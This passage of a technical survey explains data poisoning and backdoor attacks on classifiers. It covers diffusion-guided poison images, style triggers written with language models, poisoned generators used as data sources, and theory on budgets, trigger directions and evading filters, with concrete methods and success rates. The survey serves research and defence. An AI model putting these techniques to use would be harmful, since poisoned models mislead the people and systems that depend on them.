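corrected noise = estimated noise + *s* · ∇ℓ,

where ℓ is a loss calculated on the estimated finished image, ∇ℓ is its gradient with respect to the current noisy image, and *s* is the strength of the guidance. The attack has three stages:

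1. Generate images using two guidance losses. One makes the image look like the class whose label it will carry. The other is the gradient-matching loss, which the attacker applies weakly so that the image doesn't lose its class.
2. Use these images as starting points for ordinary gradient matching, with the usual limit on pixel changes.
3. Keep the images with the lowest gradient-matching loss and put them in the training set.

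The same method can plant a backdoor whose trigger never appears in the training images. The attacker creates trigger-free images whose gradient matches the one that would teach the network to mislabel triggered images, then adds them to the training set. The table compares the success rates of gradient matching when it starts from ordinary photographs and when it starts from guided images.

| Attack | Poisoned images | Ordinary photographs | Guided images |
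|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted, CIFAR-10 | 25 | 0% | 30% |
| Targeted, CIFAR-10 | 50 | 20% | 70% |
| Targeted, ImageNet | 50 | 0% | 50% |
| Targeted, ImageNet | 100 | 20% | 80% |
| Backdoor, CIFAR-10 | 25 | 13.4% | 35.3% |
| Backdoor, CIFAR-10 | 50 | 29.1% | 47.7% |

Fifty images are 0.1% of CIFAR-10 and about 0.004% of ImageNet. The targeted success rates are all multiples of 10%, which suggests that each was measured on few target images, but the advantage is large in every row. The poisoned images replaced others of the same class, but with so few, adding them without removing any should make little difference.

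The attacker in these experiments knew the design of the defender's network but not its weights. When the attacker computed images for one design and the defender used a larger network of the same family, attacks with 50 images succeeded 37.5% of the time. When the defender used a network from a different family, attacks with 100 images succeeded 13.75% of the time, while attacks with images made from ordinary photographs never succeeded.

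People assigned the guided images to the right class 96.8% of the time, compared with 93% for natural CIFAR-10 images. They saw the images from the first stage, before gradient matching changed the pixels, so the test didn't directly cover the images the attacker would insert.

The method requires a lot of preparation. Souri and colleagues trained the diffusion model on the same kind of data the defender uses, which takes all or much of the training set. They also generated many more images than they used. They suggest that a general text-to-image model might replace the one they trained, but they didn't test this.

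### Text written by language models

Attackers can already use a general-purpose generator to poison text classifiers. *Large Language Models Are Better Adversaries* (You, Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2023) describes LLMBkd, an attack that uses a writing style as its trigger. For example, the attacker asks a language model to rewrite film reviews in the style of the Bible and make them favourable. These are clean-label examples because the label "favourable" is correct. Once the classifier associates the style with favourable reviews, the attacker can rewrite an unfavourable review in biblical English to get it classified as favourable.

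You et al. used GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model, to rewrite reviews in different styles, then added them to a training set of 6,920 reviews. With a budget of 1%, or about 69 reviews, the attack succeeded 92% of the time using a biblical style. An older style-transfer model, which needs training for each style, achieved 19% with the same style and budget. Style mattered a great deal, since the attack succeeded only 26% of the time with imitation tweets.

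An attacker who knows the type of model the defender uses can make the attack more effective by training a similar classifier on clean data and inserting only the rewrites that this classifier is least likely to label favourable. These have a higher loss, so they change the weights more during training, and learning the style may be the easiest way to fit them. This selection raised the success rate of the biblical style to 97%, and that of a cruder trigger, the inserted sentence "I watch this 3D movie", from 19% to 86%.

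A film review in a biblical style still reads oddly even when it is correctly labelled. *The Ultimate Cookbook for Invisible Poison* (You and Lowd, 2025) therefore uses only one attribute of a style as the trigger, such as informal language. The table gives the paper's results on film reviews with 5% poisoned data. The last column shows the rate at which people failed to detect the attack.

| Trigger | Success rate | Missed by people |
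|---|---|---|
| Fixed inserted sentence | 95.7% | 22.1% |
| Full tweet style | 88.2% | 54.3% |
| One attribute of tweet style | 97.3% | 64.3% |

The inserted sentence scored best of the three triggers on an automatic measure of text quality, but people noticed it most often. Studies that rely on such measures may therefore overestimate how well an attack would avoid detection by people. People noticed even the subtlest trigger some of the time.

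An attacker who uses a language model only has to write instructions and avoids the training that pGAN and guided diffusion require. *Stealthy Backdoor Attacks against LLMs Based on Natural Style Triggers* (2026) calls style triggers of this kind practical and scalable, though its targets are language models rather than classifiers.

### Poisoned generators as suppliers of training data

A defender who is short of labelled images may download a diffusion model and generate more. If the attacker published that model, the attacker doesn't need access to the training set, because the defender inserts the poisoned examples. The number of poisoned examples depends on how many images the defender generates.

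In *Data-Chain Backdoor* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2025), the attacker adds a trigger to images of one target class and trains a diffusion model on these and clean images of the other classes. The model learns the trigger as part of the target class's appearance. A defender who prompts the model with the class's ordinary name gets correctly labelled images that contain the trigger.

The main test used CIFAR-10. The defender trained a classifier on equal numbers of real and generated images, so if the attacker had put the trigger on every target-class image, poisoned images made up 5% of the training set. The table compares success rates for triggers placed directly on the classifier's training images with those for triggers that passed through the generator. The last two columns show results when the attacker put the trigger on half as many images.

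| Trigger | Direct, 5% | Through generator, 5% | Direct, 2.5% | Through generator, half poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stripes (SIG) | 96.8% | 99.6% | 91.4% | 76.3% |
| Corner marks (LC) | 67.3% | 72.2% | 36.2% | 14.1% |
| Computed noise (Narcissus) | 98.8% | 63.3% | 97.9% | 58.6% |
| Separate pattern for each image (COMBAT) | 97.7% | 75.0% | 93.3% | 63.5% |

Simple triggers kept almost all of their effect when every target-class image carried them. Fine-grained triggers lost a quarter to a third of their effect because the generator reproduced them less accurately. Attack success fell further when only half of the images carried the trigger, because the generator then reproduced it less consistently.

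Few attackers would train a large image generator from scratch. Lu and colleagues therefore also fine-tuned Stable Diffusion, a widely used open model, in about an hour. Simply fine-tuning it on images with the COMBAT trigger gave a success rate of only 2.5%. The model compresses images before processing them, which blurs fine patterns, and its denoising steps smooth away much of what remains.

The researchers designed a trigger that survives blurring and looks the same in every image, trained the generator to keep triggered images distinct from clean ones, and added clean images of the other classes to the fine-tuning objective. These changes raised the attack's success rate to 46.5%. Without the added clean images, the rate was only 0.2%, because the trigger also appeared in images of other classes and so no longer predicted the target class. With the striped trigger, the rate reached 63.7%.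 In these fine-tuning tests, the attacker used a stronger trigger on the test images than in the generator's training data, so the rates might be lower at equal strength.

Aiken, Branco and colleagues (2026), in *TEMPO-Diffusion*, studied a generator that inserts a pattern into only some of its images. Earlier backdoors in diffusion models usually required the attacker to place a signal in the random noise from which generation starts, which an attacker can't do on the defender's computer. In this attack, the attacker trains the model to associate a small noise pattern with a malicious output during part of the denoising process. Ordinary noise then triggers this behaviour some of the time, presumably when it resembles the pattern. Smaller noise patterns trigger it more often. On German traffic signs (the GTSRB dataset), a 4×4 pattern produced malicious images about 15% of the time and an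 8×8 pattern about 1%.

The malicious images contained a magenta square. In the experiment's three versions, a request for the affected class could return images of one other class, images of any class, or correctly labelled images, all with the square. The defender trained a classifier entirely on generated images. CALISA is a set of Canadian and US traffic signs with 40 classes. The first two numerical columns are for a slow image generation method, and the last is for a faster one that defenders are more likely to use.

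| Dataset | Content of malicious images | Share of affected class | Success, slow method | Success, fast method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | One other class | 28.5% | 90.6% | 69.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | Any class | 15.0% | 95.0% | 69.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | Correct class | 8.8% | 96.5% | 49.2% |
| GTSRB | One other class | 22.3% | 80.3% | 98.5% |
| GTSRB | Any class | 6.2% | 98.5% | 79.0% |
| GTSRB | Correct class | 11.5% | 28.4% | 17.6% |
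| CALISA | One other class | 2.7% | 100% | 53.8% |
| CALISA | Any class | 18.4% | 86.9% | 96.5% |
| CALISA | Correct class | 11.7% | 64.4% | 28.6% |

The attack on CALISA that succeeded every time needed only about 27 malicious images out of 40,000, since the defender generated 1,000 images per class and 2.7% of those in one class contained the square. The fast method produced the square slightly more often, in 3.9% of images, but its success rate was only 54%, so the share of malicious images is a poor predictor of success.

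Correctly labelled images were much less effective on the traffic signs. A classifier can identify a correctly labelled sign by its ordinary features, so it relies little on the square. When an image of one sign has another sign's label, the square is the only feature that accounts for the label.

Both studies assume that the defender trusts a downloaded model and relies heavily on its output, and that the attacker can later add the trigger to inputs. Aiken and colleagues chose a magenta square, which is easy to see, so that software could count it. They expect that real attackers could use subtler patterns, but these experiments didn't test that.

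### Poisoned data and poor data

Synthetic data can harm a classifier even without an attacker. A weak generator may produce images that are blurred, too similar to one another or of the wrong object for their label. These faults tend to raise the classifier's error on ordinary inputs, which a defender can detect by comparing it with a classifier trained only on real data. This comparison can miss a backdoor, because synthetic data that carries one may leave accuracy on those inputs unchanged or even improve it.

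In Lu and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments, adding synthetic images improved the classifier's accuracy whether or not the generator was poisoned. Accuracy was 93.8% with real images alone, 94.5% with added images from a clean generator, and between 94.2% and 94.6% with added images from poisoned ones. On a standard measure of image quality, where lower is better, the clean generator scored 9.0 and the one with the striped trigger scored 9.5. A defender who kept only generators that produced good images and improved accuracy would have accepted both generators.

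By contrast, their failed attempt to fine-tune Stable Diffusion scored 79 on the same measure, about three times as bad as the successful version, but the backdoor worked only 2.5% of the time. Although the attacker had deliberately tampered with this model, it was mostly a poor generator rather than an effective source of poison.

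## Which features and labels do the most damage

*What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (Suya, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) tested four of the linear-classifier attacks described earlier: influence, KKT, min-max and the attack that adds points one at a time. The four usually did similar damage on the same dataset, but the damage varied greatly between datasets. The features and label a poisoned example can have therefore seem to matter more than the method used to find it.

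### Position along the separating direction

A linear classifier's loss on an example depends only on the example's label and score. In a classifier with two features and weights (1, 0), the first feature separates the classes and the second is irrelevant. A point at (4, 0) with label −1 has a hinge loss of 5. Moving it to (4, 3), parallel to the boundary, leaves the loss at 5. A point at (0, 4) is as far from the origin as the first point, but its loss is 1.

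The two points also change different weights. When the hinge loss is above zero, training changes the weights in proportion to *yx*. The point at (4, 0) therefore reduces the first weight, which separates the classes. The point at (0, 4) doesn't change the first weight but gives the second feature a negative weight, which tilts the boundary. A small weight on one irrelevant feature causes few errors, but small weights on thousands of them can together cause many.

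### Why some data resist insertion

Suya and colleagues worked out the best attack on a simple one-feature problem. The two classes are equally common and normally distributed with the same spread, the classifier uses the hinge loss, and poisoned points can lie anywhere between −*u* and *u*. The classifier's weight is either +1 or −1, so training determines only its sign and the position of the boundary. They proved that the attacker needs at most two kinds of point, one at −*u* with label +1 and one at *u* with label −1.

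The attack either reverses the classifier or only shifts its boundary. In the first section's example, with class means of −1 and +1 and standard deviations of 1, the correct classifier has an average hinge loss of 0.40 on clean data and the reversed one has 2.01. If half the poisoned points are at each end, their average loss is 1 + *u* under the correct classifier and zero under the reversed one. The reversed classifier has the lower total loss once ε(1 + *u*) exceeds 1.61. With a budget of 3%, the attacker must place points about 53 units from the centre to reach this threshold, which raises the error from 15.9% to 84.1%. If the points have to be closer than that, the best attack shifts the boundary by 0.075 and raises the error by less than 0.1 percentage points.

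The same calculation for other class distributions gives the following distances, again with a budget of 3%.

| Class means | Standard deviation | Error on clean data | Distance needed to reverse the classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 and +1 | 1 | 15.9% | 53 |
| −1 and +1 | 0.5 | 2.3% | 59 |
| −2 and +2 | 1 | 2.3% | 96 |

When the classes are farther apart or less spread out, fitting the poisoned points raises the loss on clean data more. This makes the attack harder, but it does more harm if it succeeds, because a reversed classifier makes more errors when the classes are well separated.

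Real classifiers can have weights of any size, and giving poisoned points more room then has a more gradual effect. Extreme poisoned points make training shrink the weight, because a smaller weight reduces their loss. The scores of clean points then bunch together around zero, so a slight shift of the boundary misclassifies many of them. In tests on artificial data, Suya and colleagues found that once *u* was large enough, the error rose steadily with it, and that poisoning did more damage when the classes were less separated.

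With many features, they measure three quantities along the weight vector of the classifier trained on clean data:

- the distance between the two class means (separability);
- the standard deviation within the classes;
- the distance between the two most extreme permitted points (the attacker's room).

Dividing separability by each of the other two quantities gives ratios that don't depend on the length of the weight vector. Data with high ratios should be hard to poison.

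A theorem supports this for any data distribution. For the hinge loss, and leaving aside the penalty on large weights, the error after the best attack is at most

(clean classifier's average loss on clean data) + ε · (1 + attacker's room).

Training could always return the clean classifier, so the poisoned classifier's combined loss can't exceed the clean one's. Good separation and a small spread reduce the first term, and limited room reduces the second. The limit is loose. Even with the weights that made it tightest, Suya and colleagues got an approximate limit of 20.1% for telling the digits 1 and 7 apart, while the best known attack reached 3.6%. For a set of dog and fish photographs, the figures were 34.9% and 8.7%.

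### How well these factors predict damage

The next table gives results for a linear SVM with 3% poisoned data and no filters beyond the limits on valid inputs. Adult is a set of census records used to predict income, Dogfish contains the dog and fish photographs, and Enron is the spam dataset. Filtered Enron leaves out the 3% of emails closest to the boundary.

| Dataset | Error on clean data | Increase after attack (points) | Separability ÷ standard deviation | Separability ÷ room |
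|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits 1 and 7 | 1.2% | 2.4 | 6.25 | 0.23 |
| Digits 6 and 9 | 0.3% | 2.7 | 6.92 | 0.24 |
| Adult | 21.5% | 3.2 | 9.65 | 0.33 |
| Digits 4 and 9 | 4.3% | 6.6 | 4.44 | 0.14 |
| Dogfish | 0.8% | 7.9 | 5.14 | 0.05 |
| Enron | 2.9% | 31.9 | 1.18 | 0.01 |
| Filtered Enron | 0.2% | 33.1 | 1.18 | 0.01 |

The two ratios distinguish the resistant datasets from the vulnerable ones, but the error on clean data does not. Adult has the highest clean-data error but is hard to poison, while Filtered Enron has the lowest and is the easiest to poison. Neither ratio is sufficient alone. Dogfish is better separated relative to its spread than the digits 4 and 9, but poisoning damaged it more, presumably because the attacker can choose poisoned points from a wider range.

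Adult fits the pattern only because Suya and colleagues calculated the ratios from test examples that the clean classifier got right. They did this because an increase in error comes from inputs that were previously classified correctly. With all test examples included, Adult's first ratio falls from 9.65 to 1.45, not far from Enron's. The seven datasets are also not all independent, since three are pairs of digits from MNIST and two are versions of Enron.

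Better evidence comes from changing one dataset at a time. For the digits 1 and 7, Suya and colleagues raised the highest permitted pixel value from 1 to 10, which gave the attacker more room without changing the clean data. The error added by poisoning rose from 2.4 to 15.6 points. Such images are impossible in practice, but the test isolates the effect of the extra room. In another test, they replaced digits far from the boundary with repeated copies of digits close to it. The first ratio fell from 6.25 to 4.55, and the added error rose to 8.1 points. The second ratio also fell, so this test doesn't isolate the effect of separability.

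Restricting which examples the attacker can insert isn't always enough. When filters raised Enron's second ratio from 0.01 to 0.11, the classes remained as poorly separated as before, and the attack still raised error by 25.6 percentage points.

The same photographs can be easy or hard to poison, because the ratios depend on the features. Suya and colleagues trained linear classifiers to distinguish trucks from ships, using features from several neural networks. Features from networks that were deeper or trained for longer had higher ratios, and poisoning did less damage. The correlation between the damage and each ratio was −0.98. When the networks were trained without any images of trucks or ships, the correlation weakened to −0.66 for the first ratio and −0.90 for the second.

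The ratios are less reliable for comparing neural networks with different designs. The ratios calculated from the networks' internal features were higher for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 than for a small convolutional network on MNIST, so the ResNet-18 should have been harder to poison. But the ResNet-18 lost more accuracy under gradient cancelling. Stronger attacks may exist, so this doesn't show which network is more vulnerable.

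### Two distinct points are enough

Koh and colleagues proved that for two-class SVMs and logistic regression, an attacker never needs more than two distinct poisoned examples, one with each label. If any set of *m* poisoned examples makes training produce certain weights, then at most *m* copies of two examples produce the same weights. The theorem holds only if the feasible set for each class is fixed and convex, meaning any point on a line between two permitted points is also permitted. The number of copies may be fractional, in which case the attacker has to round it.

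The proof starts from the condition behind the KKT attack, that all the gradients sum to zero at the trained weights. Poisoned examples affect this condition only through the sum of their gradients, so any other set with the same sum produces the same weights. For an SVM, an example with positive hinge loss has the gradient −*yx*. Suppose the weights are (1, 0) and the attacker has inserted points at (4, 0), (2, 3) and (0, 6), all labelled −1. Their gradients add up to (6, 9). Three copies of the points' average, (2, 3), give the same sum. The attacker can use this point because the feasible set is convex, and it has positive loss because all three original points do. The attacker can therefore replace all the points labelled −1 with copies of one point, then do the same for the points labelled +1.

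Logistic regression needs one more step, because badly fitted examples have larger gradients relative to their features. The replacement is therefore an average weighted towards those examples. With one feature and a model weight of 1, two points labelled −1, at 0 and 2, have the same combined gradient as about 1.77 copies of a point at 1.28. Koh and colleagues prove that the number of copies needed never exceeds the number of points replaced.

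The theorem shows that spreading points over more than two positions gives an attacker no extra power, so the attacker can search for two positions instead of hundreds. This holds for any number of features and any weights that an attacker can reach. The theorem doesn't specify where to put the two points or guarantee that they will do much damage.

Clustering also makes poisoned points look more normal to some filters. A filter that measures how far each example is from its nearest neighbours finds several right beside a clustered point. A filter that looks for departures from the data's main patterns may treat a large enough cluster as one of them. Training is also more likely to fit a cluster than a lone point, because one change to the weights reduces the loss on every copy. When Koh and colleagues ran a version of the influence attack on Enron that used separate points, two of the five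 filters they tested held the error to 11% or less.

Clustering the poisoned examples is less useful against a filter that measures distance to the class mean, since a few poisoned examples barely move that mean. A defender could also delete exact duplicates, but the attacker can add a little random noise to each copy.

### Which labels pull hardest

A poisoned example affects training most when its label is the opposite of the one the clean classifier would give it. In the one-feature problem, a point at 10 with label +1 has zero hinge loss, so it has no effect on training. With label −1, its loss is 11. In logistic regression, every example has some effect, but at a score of 5 the wrong label produces a gradient about 150 times as large as the right one does.

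A wrong label does much less damage when the attacker can't also choose the features. Koh and colleagues tested an attack that inserted test emails with flipped labels, picking those that the clean classifier would fit badly and the poisoned one would fit well. With a 3% budget, it raised the error on Enron by only 2 percentage points, even though the only defence was a distance-based filter. Their attacks that also chose the features raised it by 15 to 20 points against a wider range of filters.

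The best way to divide the budget between the two labels depends on the attacker's goal. In the symmetric one-feature problem, an attacker trying to shift the boundary should give every poisoned point the same label, because the pulls of an even split cancel. An even split is best for reversing the classifier, but by a small margin. With a 3% budget, putting all the points at one end instead adds about 0.04 to the required distance of 53.

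Real datasets are rarely symmetric, so attackers use a rule of thumb or a search to decide how to divide the poisoned examples between the classes. For the influence attack, Koh and colleagues divided them in inverse proportion to the class sizes. If 70% of the clean examples are positive, 30% of the poisoned ones are positive. For the KKT attack, they tried seven divisions, from all positive to all negative, and kept the one that caused the most errors.

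Requiring clean labels can remove most of an inserted point's pull on the classifier. Suppose a person would assign every value below 0 to the lower class. A clean-label point for that class can't lie above 0, so its hinge loss is at most 1, compared with 11 for a mislabelled point at 10. This assumes that the person and the classifier draw the boundary in the same place. They can disagree, as with a dictionary message, which is correctly labelled spam but contains so many ordinary words that the filter would score it as legitimate. Clean labels therefore restrict an attacker less when the features can change a lot without changing how a person would label the example.

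The main drawback of using correct labels in a targeted attack is that it takes more examples and computation, since mislabelled copies of the target would be enough if the labels could be wrong. In the earlier backdoor tests on generated traffic signs, correct labels also made the attack much less successful.

Koh and colleagues point out that a clean-label example, whose label looks right to a person, can still be a statistical outlier, so an automatic filter may catch it. Their own poisoned examples get past filters but may have labels that a person would recognise as wrong.

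### Poisoned examples must be valid inputs

An attacker may calculate an ideal point that no real input can match. Pixels have a minimum and maximum value, and an email can't contain half a word or a negative number of words. Whole-number counts also break the convexity that the two-point theorem requires, because the average of an email that mentions a word once and an email that mentions it twice would have to mention it one and a half times.

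The random rounding described earlier preserves each word's expected count but moves the email further from other emails. Suppose the ideal email has a count of 0.1 for each of 1,000 words. Its distance from an empty email is the square root of 1,000 × 0.01, or about 3.2. After rounding, about 100 of the words appear once and the rest are absent, so the distance is about 10. A filter based on distance might accept the ideal email and reject the rounded one.

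Koh and colleagues therefore limit the expected squared distance after rounding, instead of the distance before it. For each word, the expected squared count is *x* if the ideal count *x* lies between 0 and 1, 3*x* − 2 if it lies between 1 and 2, and so on in straight segments. A standard solver can handle these segments, and it tends to return counts that are already close to whole numbers. Without this correction, the influence attack on Enron caused a few percentage points less test error.

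Rounding also scatters the copies of a point because each copy rounds differently. Koh and colleagues generated fewer rounded emails and inserted each one two or three times to restore some of the clustering.

Limits that are easy to state for the original input can be hard to express in a network's internal features. Koh and colleagues let the attacker choose any feature values for the Dogfish dataset, whose features come from a neural network. An attacker who can only submit photographs would have to find one that produces those values, so the Dogfish results may overstate what such an attacker could do.

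### Different goals need different positions

An indiscriminate attacker wants to move the decision boundary for ordinary inputs, so the most effective points to insert are extreme but permitted values along the direction that separates the classes. Such points would cause unwanted errors for an attacker with either of the other two goals.

A targeted attacker needs to change one input's score without changing the others. The attacker therefore wants points that are close to the target in the network's internal features, as in feature collision, and that have the label the attacker wants the classifier to give the target.

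A backdoor attacker looks for a direction in which few clean examples lie. *When Stronger Triggers Backfire* (2026), a theoretical analysis of backdoors in linear classifiers, concludes that a trigger of fixed strength works best along the direction in which clean data vary least. *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective* (2023) recommends the direction in which the density of clean data falls fastest. For normally distributed data, these are the same direction.

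Under the formula for mislabelled copies given earlier, a trigger's success depends heavily on the direction in which it shifts the input. Suppose the trigger adds 4 to one normally distributed feature, the budget is 1%, and a clean classifier would never give these inputs the target label. If the feature's standard deviation is 1, clean examples are 0.03% as dense at the shifted position as at the centre, and a typical triggered input receives the target label with a probability of about 97%. If the standard deviation is 10, clean examples are still 92% as dense there, and the probability is about 1%.

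Sparse regions also keep the backdoor from affecting ordinary inputs, so Wang and colleagues trained their generator to steer triggered images into those regions. Low variance therefore makes indiscriminate attacks harder when it lies along the direction that separates the classes, but makes backdoor attacks easier when it lies along an otherwise unused direction.

The two theoretical analyses differ on how strong the trigger should be. *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective* finds that larger triggers are more successful, and in the example above, increasing the shift from 3 to 4 raises the probability of the target label from 47% to 97%. *When Stronger Triggers Backfire* keeps the trigger on later inputs at a fixed strength and finds that the classifier's reliance on the trigger direction rises with the strength of the training trigger up to a point, then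 falls. It probably falls because a very strong training trigger needs only a small weight to fit the poisoned labels, so a weaker trigger on a later input adds too little to the score to change its class.

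## How damage grows with the number of insertions

Inserting 250 examples adds 2.5% to a training set of 10,000 clean examples, but only 0.00025% to one of 100 million. Collecting more clean data therefore dilutes an attack that depends on the poisoned share. It doesn't help against an attack that depends on the absolute number of poisoned examples, and gathering the data from more outside sources gives the attacker more chances to insert them. Indiscriminate attacks generally seem to need to poison a certain share of the training data, while some backdoor attacks need a number of examples that hardly changes as the training set grows.

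### Why indiscriminate attacks need a share

An attacker who wants training to produce particular weights has to make the summed gradients of the clean and poisoned examples cancel at those weights. With ten times as much clean data of the same kind, the clean sum is about ten times as large. If the size of each poisoned example's gradient is limited, the attacker then needs about ten times as many poisoned examples.

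The earlier one-feature example with the squared loss, where feature values were limited to between −30 and 30, illustrates this. At a weight of zero, where every prediction is about to flip, the average clean gradient is −1, and a point at −30 with label +1 has a gradient of +30. The attacker reverses the classifier by inserting more than one such point for every 30 clean ones. That takes 7 points for 200 clean examples, 667 for 20,000 and 66,667 for 2 million, which is a budget of about 3.3% each time.

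The proportional growth depends on the limit at −30. If the defender accepted any value, a single point at −201 would reverse the classifier trained on 200 clean examples, and a single point at −20,001 would reverse the one trained on 20,000.

Suya and colleagues prove a lower bound on the number of insertions needed to reach given target parameters θ\*. Training returns the weights with the lowest total loss, so the attacker has to make θ\* beat every alternative θ. Leaving aside the penalty on large weights, the number of insertions must be at least

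(*L*(θ\*; *D*) − *L*(θ; *D*)) / max [ℓ(θ; *x*, *y*) − ℓ(θ\*; *x*, *y*)].

The numerator is the alternative's advantage on the clean data, summed over the clean examples, so it grows in proportion to their number. The denominator is the most of that advantage that one permitted example can offset, and it depends only on which examples the defender accepts.

In the earlier hinge-loss problem, where the weight could only be +1 or −1, the reversed classifier's average loss on clean data was 1.61 higher than the correct classifier's, or 322 higher in total for 200 clean points. If the attacker can insert points up to 53 units from the centre, each one offsets at most 54 of this difference, so reversing the classifier takes at least six inserted points.

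Every alternative θ gives a valid bound, so Suya and colleagues computed one for each classifier that their one-at-a-time attack produced along the way and kept the highest. The table compares this bound with the number of insertions the attack used against linear SVMs. The percentages in the table are budgets.

| Dataset | Clean examples | Test error after attack | Lower bound | Insertions used |
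|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits 1 and 7 | 13,007 | 5.4% | 874 (6.7%) | 1,737 (13.4%) |
| Digits 1 and 7 | 13,007 | 9.8% | 3,850 (29.6%) | 5,458 (42.0%) |
| Digits 1 and 7 | 13,007 | 14.1% | 4,904 (37.7%) | 6,192 (47.6%) |
| Dogfish | 1,800 | 10.2% | 15 (0.8%) | 32 (1.8%) |
| Dogfish | 1,800 | 18.0% | 45 (2.5%) | 89 (4.9%) |
| Dogfish | 1,800 | 28.3% | 83 (4.6%) | 169 (9.4%) |

For some of these classifiers, a better attack might need only half as many insertions. The attacks on three subpopulations of the census data had less room for improvement, because the bound was between 86% and 89% of the number of insertions used. Suya and colleagues couldn't calculate the bound for logistic regression because they had no reliable way to find the largest loss gap in the denominator. None of these experiments varied the size of the training set, so they didn't test the proportional growth that follows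 from the formula.

### The minimum share for a chosen set of weights

In 2023, Lu and colleagues expressed the requirement directly as a share. Suppose that, at the target parameters, the clean data pull the weights back towards zero. The poisoned examples must then pull them outward by the same amount. In logistic regression, an example's outward pull along the weights is *t*/(1 + e*ᵗ*), where *t* is its label multiplied by its score. This is never more than about 0.278, which it reaches at *t* = 1.28. An example with a much higher *t* already fits so well that it has little gradient left, and one with a negative *t* pulls inward. If *b* is the average inward pull of a clean example, the budget must be at least

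τ = *b* / 0.278.

The attacker cannot lower this minimum share by choosing more extreme features. If the clean data pull the target weights outward, there is no minimum share, because a badly fitted example can pull them inward with unlimited strength. Least-squares regression has no minimum either, since the attacker can choose any number as the label. Lu and colleagues conclude that, if the inserted examples are unrestricted, any share above zero can produce any weights in least-squares regression.

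The minimum budget varies greatly between target weights, even when they cause the same errors. In the one-feature problem, with logistic regression and no limit on feature values, a weight of −1 requires about 3.1 poisoned examples for every clean one. A weight of −0.1 requires a budget of 20%, and a weight of −0.01 requires 1.8%. All three weights give the same predictions, all of them wrong. Reaching −0.01 with a 1.8% budget requires poisoned points at −128, so a limit on feature values that excludes such points would prevent it. A high τ therefore shows that an attacker can't reach one set of weights with a small budget, but the attacker may be able to cause the same errors with other weights.

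Lu and colleagues tested the threshold τ on an artificial dataset with two features and 200 points. They chose many target classifiers that misclassified every point. Gradient cancelling, their attack from the section on neural networks, reduced accuracy from 100% to 0 whenever the budget was at least τ, but not when it was lower.

The next table extends the earlier results on real images to larger budgets. It gives the drop in accuracy, in percentage points, at four budgets. The last column gives the target's own drop.

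| Classifier and dataset | τ | 3% | 10% | 100% | Budget of τ | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, MNIST | 115% | about 23 | 63.8 | 67.0 | 69.7 | 70.9 |
| Three-layer network, MNIST | 248% | 6.1 | 9.8 | 12.1 | 19.1 | 20.0 |
| Convolutional network, MNIST | 98% | 9.6 | 20.1 | 23.8 | 23.8 | 24.8 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 129% | 13.7 | 16.4 | 18.3 | 20.0 | 21.7 |
| ResNet-34, TinyImageNet | 108% | 13.2 | 16.1 | 20.2 | 22.8 | 24.8 |

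At a budget of τ, the attack did nearly as much damage as the target weights would. The table's values of τ come from the two-class formula, which Lu and colleagues used because it predicted the results better. The minimum they prove for many classes is about 11 times lower for TinyImageNet and 4 times lower for the other datasets. Even those lower values range from roughly 10% to 60%, so a 3% budget was too small to reach any of the targets exactly. The attack still did considerable damage with 3%, because weights part of the way to a harmful target can be harmful too.

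Damage grew much more slowly than the budget. Raising the budget from 3% to 100%, or 33 times as many examples, increased the damage from gradient cancelling by a factor of only 1.3 to 2.9. This is partly because the attacker aimed for a fixed target, which limits the damage. The curves flatten near that limit, so they don't show how much damage the same budget could do with a more harmful target. TGDA, the weaker attack, gained more from a larger budget. Its damage to ResNet-18 rose from 5.5 to 17.2 points, close to the 18.3 from gradient cancelling. How well the attacker computes the examples therefore matters most when the budget is small.

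### Measurements at a fixed share

The same share of poisoned examples can do less damage to a larger training set. In 2022, Lu and colleagues tested two older attacks, the SVM attack of Biggio and colleagues and back-gradient optimisation, on the digits 1 and 7 with a 3% share. Both became less effective as the training set grew, even though the number of poisoned images grew with it. The digits generated by pGAN showed the same pattern at a fixed 20% share.

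The number of poisoned points these attacks needed therefore grew faster than the clean data did. One likely reason is that a few hundred images with 784 pixels each leave many of the weights loosely determined, so poisoned examples can shift them more easily than they could with a larger training set. The attacks' design may also have contributed, since both adjust poisoned points one at a time, which gets harder with more points. Experiments on small samples can therefore mislead, because a poisoning budget that ruins a classifier trained on 100 images may do little to one trained on 10,000.

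Khan and Abusaqer (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, measured how damage changes with the share of training data poisoned for three simple classifiers. One was a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, here 100. They used 8,000 training images each from MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing pictures. In one attack, they gave randomly chosen training images a random wrong label. The table shows the drop in accuracy in percentage points.

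| Dataset | Classifier | Clean accuracy | 5% relabelled | 10% relabelled | 20% relabelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Logistic regression | 90.1% | 2.4 | 4.2 | 7.1 |
| MNIST | Linear SVM | 84.0% | 2.8 | 3.6 | 5.0 |
| MNIST | Random forest | 94.8% | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Logistic regression | 83.0% | 1.9 | 3.2 | 5.0 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Linear SVM | 76.7% | 5.2 | 6.6 | 6.0 |
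| Fashion-MNIST | Random forest | 84.6% | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.2 |

Damage to logistic regression rose steadily with the number of wrong labels, but four times as many wrong labels did less than three times the damage. The random forest barely changed, presumably because scattered wrong labels cause different trees to make mistakes on different inputs, and the trees' vote cancels most of them. Each figure comes from one run with 2,000 test images, so differences of half a point mean little.

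These attacks relabel existing images instead of inserting new ones. Relabelling 20% of 8,000 images leaves 1,600 mislabelled images and 6,400 correct ones, a wrong-to-correct ratio of 25%. An attacker who could only insert examples would need 2,000 mislabelled images to reach that ratio, because all 8,000 correct ones would remain. When Lu and colleagues inserted mislabelled digits in 2022 with a 3% budget, logistic regression lost 1.5 points and their two networks lost 0.05 points or less. The rule for choosing the wrong labels and the size of the training set also differed, so the comparison is only rough.

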